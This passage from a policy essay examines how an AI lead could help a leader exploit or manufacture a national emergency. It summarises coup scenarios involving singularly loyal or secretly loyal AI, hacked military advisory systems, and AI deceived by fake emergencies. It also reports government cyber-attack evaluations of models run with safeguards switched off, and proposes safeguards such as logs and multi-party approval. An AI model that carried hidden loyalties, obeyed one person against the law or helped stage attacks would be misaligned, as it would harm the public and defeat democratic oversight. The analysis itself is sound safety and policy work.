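Much of this is a forecast, and Rozenshtein's claim that AI would end an era of temporary emergencies is doubtful, because he also counts more than 40 national emergencies that were still in force when he spoke. AI would be making an old problem worse. He may also overstate how far judges defer to the president. He cited President Trump's tariffs as an example of broad emergency power, but the Supreme Court later ruled against them. The ruling came only after the tariffs had taken effect, and that delay supports his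 point about speed, as does the Commerce Department's hasty order on Anthropic's models.

### Replies to Rozenshtein

Legislators can use AI too. In the few hours that senators had to read the final CARES Act, an AI system could have summarised it, compared it with earlier drafts and listed the clauses unrelated to the virus. With the Patriot Act in 2001, it could have shown members within minutes that negotiators had removed email tracing from the list of powers due to expire.

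This helps only when the important facts are in the text. No system could have learned from the wording of section 215 that a secret court had approved the collection of everyone's telephone records. In 1964 members of Congress had time to read the short resolution, but they did not have the intercepts that cast doubt on the second Tonkin attack.

The president's opponents may also have models that are almost as good. Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised forecasting systems. A six-month lead is short in ordinary politics but longer than most policy windows. Access can also be unequal. In 2026 the US government approved a list of organisations that could use Anthropic's Mythos. AI companies also test models that nobody outside the company can use. Anthropic and OpenAI were testing such models when they discovered the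 weaknesses in cryptography.

Even equal access to AI models would leave the companies that build them with an advantage. In their study of debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues point out that these companies could influence a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. They also suggest, more hopefully, that cheap and persuasive AI could help small charities and grassroots campaigners compete with richer rivals.

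The strongest reply is that AI cannot create trust or supply votes. gabsherm observes that members of Congress usually listen to close and trusted sources, often their own staff, before outside experts. Such relationships take years to build. A lack of votes is an even harder limit. Hungary's opposition had good arguments and a reasonable compromise in March 2020, but even a perfect AI adviser would not have given it a majority. A president who already has a majority or needs no vote gains the most from a faster and more obedient administration.

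Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* accepts that concentrating AI expertise in the executive is risky, and argues for building it elsewhere. It proposes reviving Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which was set up in 1972 and lost its funding in 1995, or creating something similar. It also proposes giving state attorneys general technical help, and supports a bill that would let AI workers who suffer retaliation for reporting dangers go to federal court if the Labor Department has not decided their case within 180 days. The article acknowledges that spreading authority more widely could also slow down a government with a good policy.

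Rozenshtein suggests some similar remedies, and would also limit emergency declarations to 30 or 60 days unless renewed. He acknowledges that a president could veto these limits or interpret them narrowly, and that an inspector general for AI might become too close to the agencies it inspects.

### Preparing in the open

Anyone can prepare for a window without an AI lead or any secrecy. In 2026 some people in AI policy began urging organisations to prepare for a "February 2020" moment, when AI suddenly becomes the most important issue in politics. They suggest that each organisation choose the one to three crises it considers most likely, write a detailed checklist of what to do, whom to call and which proposals to offer, and update it twice a year. Some people who had used such a plan said it helped them respond to the break-in at Hugging Face.

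Supporters of this idea also acknowledge that a group that declares an emergency too early makes it harder for everyone else to be believed later. They hope AI systems will eventually keep the checklists up to date by reading an organisation's emails. An organisation with better AI could also plan for far more than three crises.

AI companies and their allies start with a large advantage. gabsherm counts more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists working on AI and hundreds of millions of dollars in political spending, while several of the government bodies that connected safety researchers with officials have closed or lost influence.

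*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, Chatham House, March 2026) recommends writing treaties in advance, in separate parts that governments could combine to suit the crisis. One precedent is a US-led plan to cut back hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigeration. The plan was ready years before countries adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. The report also recommends direct lines between governments, joint investigations into who caused an incident, and emergency powers that take effect automatically when preset conditions are met.

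The report calls its approach "explicitly second-best". Ideally, according to the report, governments would agree before a crisis, but the rivalry between the United States and China makes that unlikely.

Other preparation is mainly about noticing an emergency in time. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines three possible emergencies: an AI system that escapes human control, the theft of a powerful model by a foreign actor, and the use of a public model to develop biological weapons. It recommends regular government interviews with AI company staff, inspectors inside the companies, a specialised emergency unit, a hotline and regular drills. Most of these measures would be useful even if Congress never passed an emergency law.

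Unlike exploiters, people who prepare this way publish their proposals, so critics can find mistakes months before a vote. Their proposals address the harm they were written for, whereas an exploiter may use any crisis to push for something they already wanted. Honest preparation can also withstand a delay, because two weeks of hearings don't make a good plan worse.

But the line between preparing for a crisis and exploiting one is not always clear. Wilkinson and colleagues write that crises "compress decision timelines" and "weaken vetoes", and an exploiter relies on the same effects. They advise preparing ways to frame a crisis, which could help the public understand it or help one side define it before anyone knows the cause. Anthropic's draft bill was somewhere between preparation and exploitation while the company was circulating it privately in Congress, because the people best placed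 to criticise it had not seen it.

Automatic emergency powers raise a similar difficulty. Debating the conditions in advance is much better than voting on them overnight, but someone still has to decide whether they have been met. If only the government has the AI systems that detect the threat, it can activate its own powers on evidence nobody else can check. Wilkinson and colleagues want courts and strict transparency rules to prevent misuse, but these would work only if judges and legislators had technical staff who could examine the evidence within days.

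## Whether an AI lead would make a crisis easier to manufacture

A government that holds all the evidence of a threat could also invent the threat. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) contains the fullest published argument that AI would help with this, as part of a wider argument that one person or a small group could use advanced AI to take over a country, even an established democracy.

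### A cyberattack blamed on another country

In one of their scenarios, a head of state moves all development of the most advanced AI into a new government agency, citing national security. Only he can use its best systems, which surpass human experts at political strategy, persuasion and legal analysis. His party wins landslide elections, and he uses the AI to watch the public and to choose which opponents to take to court. He then carries out a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure and blames a foreign power, which lets him invoke emergency powers. Eventually so few people can resist him that he dissolves the legislature.

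Davidson and colleagues give the cyberattack half a sentence, and they present the scenario as an illustration without estimating its probability. The attack also comes late in the scenario, after the leader has won elections and weakened his opponents, so the crisis completes a takeover that is already well advanced.

The scenario assumes that one person controls AI that outperforms the best human experts in the skills needed to take power, and that nobody else has anything close to it. In April 2025, the report described such AI as far beyond the systems of the time. The scenario also depends on unstated assumptions. The leader's own staff must fail to notice the attack or keep quiet about it, investigators abroad must fail to trace it or fail to convince anyone, and the law must let him act before anyone checks his evidence.

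Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, within four months of AI fully automating AI research, better software alone would produce three years of progress at recent rates. If that happened, a developer four months ahead of its rivals would have a lead as large as the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. Most of the danger in the scenario depends on this forecast, because rivals with nearly equal AI could investigate the attack and advise the opposition.

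### What a manufactured crisis needs

To succeed, a manufactured crisis needs five things:

- a convincing event, or convincing evidence of one
- a false attribution that lasts until the decision is binding
- an authority with the power to act on it
- few people who know enough to expose it
- no quick way to reverse the decision

A mistaken report met all of these conditions in the Gulf of Tonkin in 1964, without AI. Yoon Suk Yeol's alleged attempt to provoke North Korea with drones failed at the start because North Korea did not attack.

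Published tests show that AI makes it easier to break into computers, and AI-generated images and voices already fool many people. There is no comparable evidence that AI can sustain a false accusation. Law and politics mostly determine whether someone has the authority to act and whether anyone can reverse the decision.

### Causing a real attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks for AI systems to attack. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at the attack, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The later version also completed a simulated attack on an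 industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts. Such systems run machinery in factories and power stations.

AISI then built Zero Energy, a much harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. It took five months to design, build and secure. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

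The test conditions favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Tests on real software and hardware gave more modest results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the challenges rated Hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of those rated Elite.

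One person with an unrestricted model could now plausibly do damage that once required a skilled team. The tests do not show that this person could black out a region, since a real power company has people watching for intruders and may be able to run some equipment by hand. Even a successful hack may not lead to a new law, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

Ordinary users get restricted models. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to get past its safeguards against hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Davidson and colleagues note that AI company employees already use versions with few safeguards, and expect that a chief executive or head of state could demand the strongest models without any monitoring.

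A lead in hacking may also be short. In 2025 the best open models, which anyone could download, were 6 to 10 months behind the most advanced models in AISI's internal tests, and AISI later found a narrower gap. It warned that this did not predict whether open models would match the big advances of 2026. A short lead makes it harder for an attacker to stay ahead of investigators, but it also means more people have the means to cause an attack.

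### Faking the evidence

Faking an attack can take fewer resources than carrying one out, and people are poor at spotting fakes. In 2024 Alexander Diel and colleagues combined the results of 56 studies and found that people identified real and fake material correctly about 56% of the time, which was not clearly better than guessing. In 2025 Nuria Chandra and colleagues tested open-source detection software on fakes that had circulated online in 2024. On a standard measure of accuracy, the detectors scored 45% to 50% lower than on older test collections. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic specialists. AI-generated images and voices have improved since these studies, so detection may now be less accurate than these figures suggest.

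Fabrications have moved markets, though only briefly. In April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported explosions at the White House. US shares lost about $136 billion within minutes and recovered almost as fast. In May 2023 a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon, probably made with AI, caused a much smaller dip before the local fire department said there had been no explosion.

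Fakes have a mixed record in politics. In March 2022 a fake video showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to surrender, but he refuted it the same day and it had little effect. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording appeared in which an opposition leader seemed to discuss rigging the vote. His party finished second, but nobody has established that the recording changed the result.

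Even a genuine video can cause trouble once people know that fakes exist. At the end of 2018, Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, who had been seriously ill, appeared in a New Year's video address that some opponents called fake. A week later, soldiers attempted a coup, saying the address had deepened their doubts about his ability to govern. Later analyses found no clear sign of manipulation.

The Pentagon and Zelensky fakes failed quickly because someone with direct knowledge could contradict them in public. Far fewer people would be able to contradict a forged intercept or server log. Legislators today could not check a secret report on a cyberattack, just as Congress could not check the Tonkin intercepts. There seems to be no published test of whether intelligence analysts can recognise AI-forged intercepts or logs.

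### How long a false accusation lasts

Attackers have tried to shift the blame for real cyberattacks, and investigators have often worked out the truth within weeks. In February 2018, an attack disrupted computers at the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea, and the code contained clues pointing to North Korea. About two weeks later, US officials told The Washington Post that Russian military hackers had carried out the attack and planted the clues. In April 2015, a group calling itself the Cyber Caliphate claimed an attack that took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air. By June, French investigators suspected Russian hackers instead.

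Even a fast investigation can take two weeks, and a political decision in a crisis can come sooner. Congress took three days to vote for war powers in both 1964 and 2001. A false accusation therefore doesn't have to survive a full investigation, as long as the decision is hard to undo.

AI could make this period longer or shorter. An attacker with better AI might leave fewer traces, or more convincing false ones. In a passage about one AI developer sabotaging another, Davidson and colleagues raise the possibility of an untraceable attack, but they offer no evidence that AI can achieve this. Investigators, however, could use AI to examine damaged systems more quickly.

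AI companies can now find evidence of covert operations that use their systems. According to BISI, Anthropic detected a spying campaign in September 2025 that used its coding assistant against about 30 organisations, and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic announced this in November, much too late to inform a decision made in days. A leader who controlled both the AI and its records, as in the scenario, would not have to worry about an outside supplier finding the evidence.

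### Reasons not to try

Intelligence services in other countries would check the accusation. The accused government has the strongest reason to prove its innocence, and its own spies may know who was responsible, but few people would believe its denial. Allied governments would be more persuasive, especially if the leader wanted their support. Blaming a foreign power is also risky because it might prepare for war, or the leader's own public might demand one.

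Real crises are also common enough to wait for. In November 2026 the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents in the coming months (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). NCSC's *Cyber chief* predicts AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Attackers are already using cheap open models against known weaknesses (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). Someone with finished drafts and a good forecasting system could wait for one of these attacks to do serious damage.

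Waiting for a crisis takes less effort and is safer than manufacturing one, and an AI lead would help with waiting too. This is the best reason to expect that most people with such a lead would exploit crises rather than manufacture them. None of the nine decisions compared earlier is known to have followed an attack staged by the people who benefited, although a fabrication could have gone undiscovered. But waiting doesn't suit a leader with a deadline, such as an election, a trial or an impeachment vote.

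Anyone caught manufacturing a crisis would face serious consequences, as Yoon's long prison sentence over the drone flights shows. The risk of exposure grows with the number of people who know. AI could reduce that number, because the models in the Zero Energy test needed no human help. But after the attack, people still have to brief the cabinet, answer legislators' questions and enforce the emergency orders. Any of them can refuse or leak, and the soldiers' restraint in Seoul shows that even obeying slowly can matter.

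### Replacing the people who could refuse

Davidson and colleagues reply that refusal protects a country only while governments depend on people. Their example is the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when the two most senior Justice Department officials left office rather than carry out President Nixon's order to fire the prosecutor investigating Watergate. An AI system could have carried out such an order immediately.

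They describe how a government might come to rely on AI systems that are "singularly loyal", meaning they obey one person or a small group. In one scenario, a popular president announces that AI will be used throughout the executive branch, and demands that it put his instructions first and make only minimal legal checks. Some officials resign, the courts allow the plan, and loyal AI replaces the staff who might have objected. In another, the head of an AI company gives its systems a secret loyalty, which they pass on to each new generation until the government and the army are using AI that has it.

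The replacement could be partial. Davidson and colleagues note that ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Small forces can succeed when the rest of the army stays out of it, often because the coup already seems to have succeeded. In another of their scenarios, a few officers hack the AI system that advises the military and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support.

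An AI system could be tricked into helping with a manufactured crisis even if it isn't disloyal. Davidson and colleagues expect AI systems to know less about their situation than human officials do, which makes them easier to fool with false reports. If a system's rules allow harsher measures in an emergency, someone could invent an emergency just to deceive the system, without having to convince the public first.

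This reply is plausible but mostly conjecture. No government is known to have replaced its soldiers, prosecutors and election officials with AI. Researchers have trained models to hide their aims, but in 2025 Davidson and colleagues called this deception basic and easy to discover. Loyal AI at home also would not stop a foreign intelligence service from publishing what it knows.

A crisis might speed up the replacement of officials with AI. Davidson and colleagues expect heads of state to use emergency powers to introduce AI quickly, with little scrutiny, after a pandemic, a disaster or political unrest. A leader could then use one emergency to remove the people most likely to object to the next.

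### Safeguards for the first hours and days

Courts and inspectors usually work too slowly to stop a manufactured crisis. Several other safeguards could act faster, provided they are in place beforehand.

| Safeguard | What it could do within hours or days | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Several people must approve any use of AI for hacking | Stop an attack before it begins | The leader may choose all of them |
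| The government uses AI from several suppliers | Let a second system question the evidence the same day | The suppliers may share an underlying model, or the same false data |
| Automatic logs of official AI use | Alert people outside the executive at once | Without automatic alerts, a review may come weeks later |
| AI that refuses illegal or partisan orders | Refuse immediately | It may not recognise a false emergency |
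| Independent attribution before emergency powers can continue | Find contradictions in the official account within days | Identifying the culprit may take weeks |

Requiring several approvals is the only one of these measures that could prevent the attack itself. Davidson and colleagues recommend that several people, with help from AI, monitor and review any offensive use of AI hacking tools. A simple ban would be hard to apply, because defenders have to find the same flaws before they can repair them. Davidson and colleagues also recommend using the strongest models to secure governments, AI developers and essential infrastructure before those models are widely available, but that work takes months and has to be done before a crisis.

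Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that reviewing logs later helps mainly when someone needs many harmful answers from an AI system. If one action is enough, the review comes too late to stop it. They therefore also suggest that AI systems automatically alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. Logs reviewed later still have some value as a deterrent, because a leader who replaces human accomplices with AI may leave a complete record of every instruction, but only if someone other than the leader keeps a copy.

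Using several suppliers helps only if they are independent. Davidson and colleagues warn that many defence contractors could all build their products with one company's AI, so that a single hidden flaw or loyalty would affect them all. Even independent systems could reach the same wrong conclusion if the government gave them the same forged evidence. To avoid this, at least one system, or the people using it, would need direct access to the damaged computers.

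Rules against partisan use of AI can work at once if developers train the AI to follow them, whereas enforcing them through law alone is slow because someone has to discover a violation and take it to court. Davidson and colleagues propose that government AI should serve the public and each institution's official purpose, and should not help with anyone's political campaign. An order to draft an emergency decree is harder to judge, because the same order would be proper after a real attack.

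Requiring independent attribution would address a false accusation most directly, but the rule would have to allow for the time investigations take. A government could act at once, as in Ackerman's emergency constitution, but would lose its new powers after a week unless the legislature extended them. Before that vote, people outside the executive would examine the original evidence with help from technical staff. They could include legislators from every major party and experts from an allied country.

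These investigators probably could not name the culprit within a week, but they might find that the evidence did not support the official account, which would have been enough in 1964. The rule should therefore distinguish powers that depend on who carried out the attack from those that do not. A government can restore electricity or repair hospital computers without knowing who was responsible, but it needs to know before it retaliates against another country or detains people for helping that country.

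Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections. But they reply that a government cannot on its own change its contracts with AI suppliers, and that many leaders would try to seize power only if an easy opportunity appeared. The second point is more convincing for leaders who might exploit a crisis than for those who would manufacture one. A leader prepared to attack their own country's infrastructure is already making a determined effort, so the protections that matter most against them are the ones other people control.
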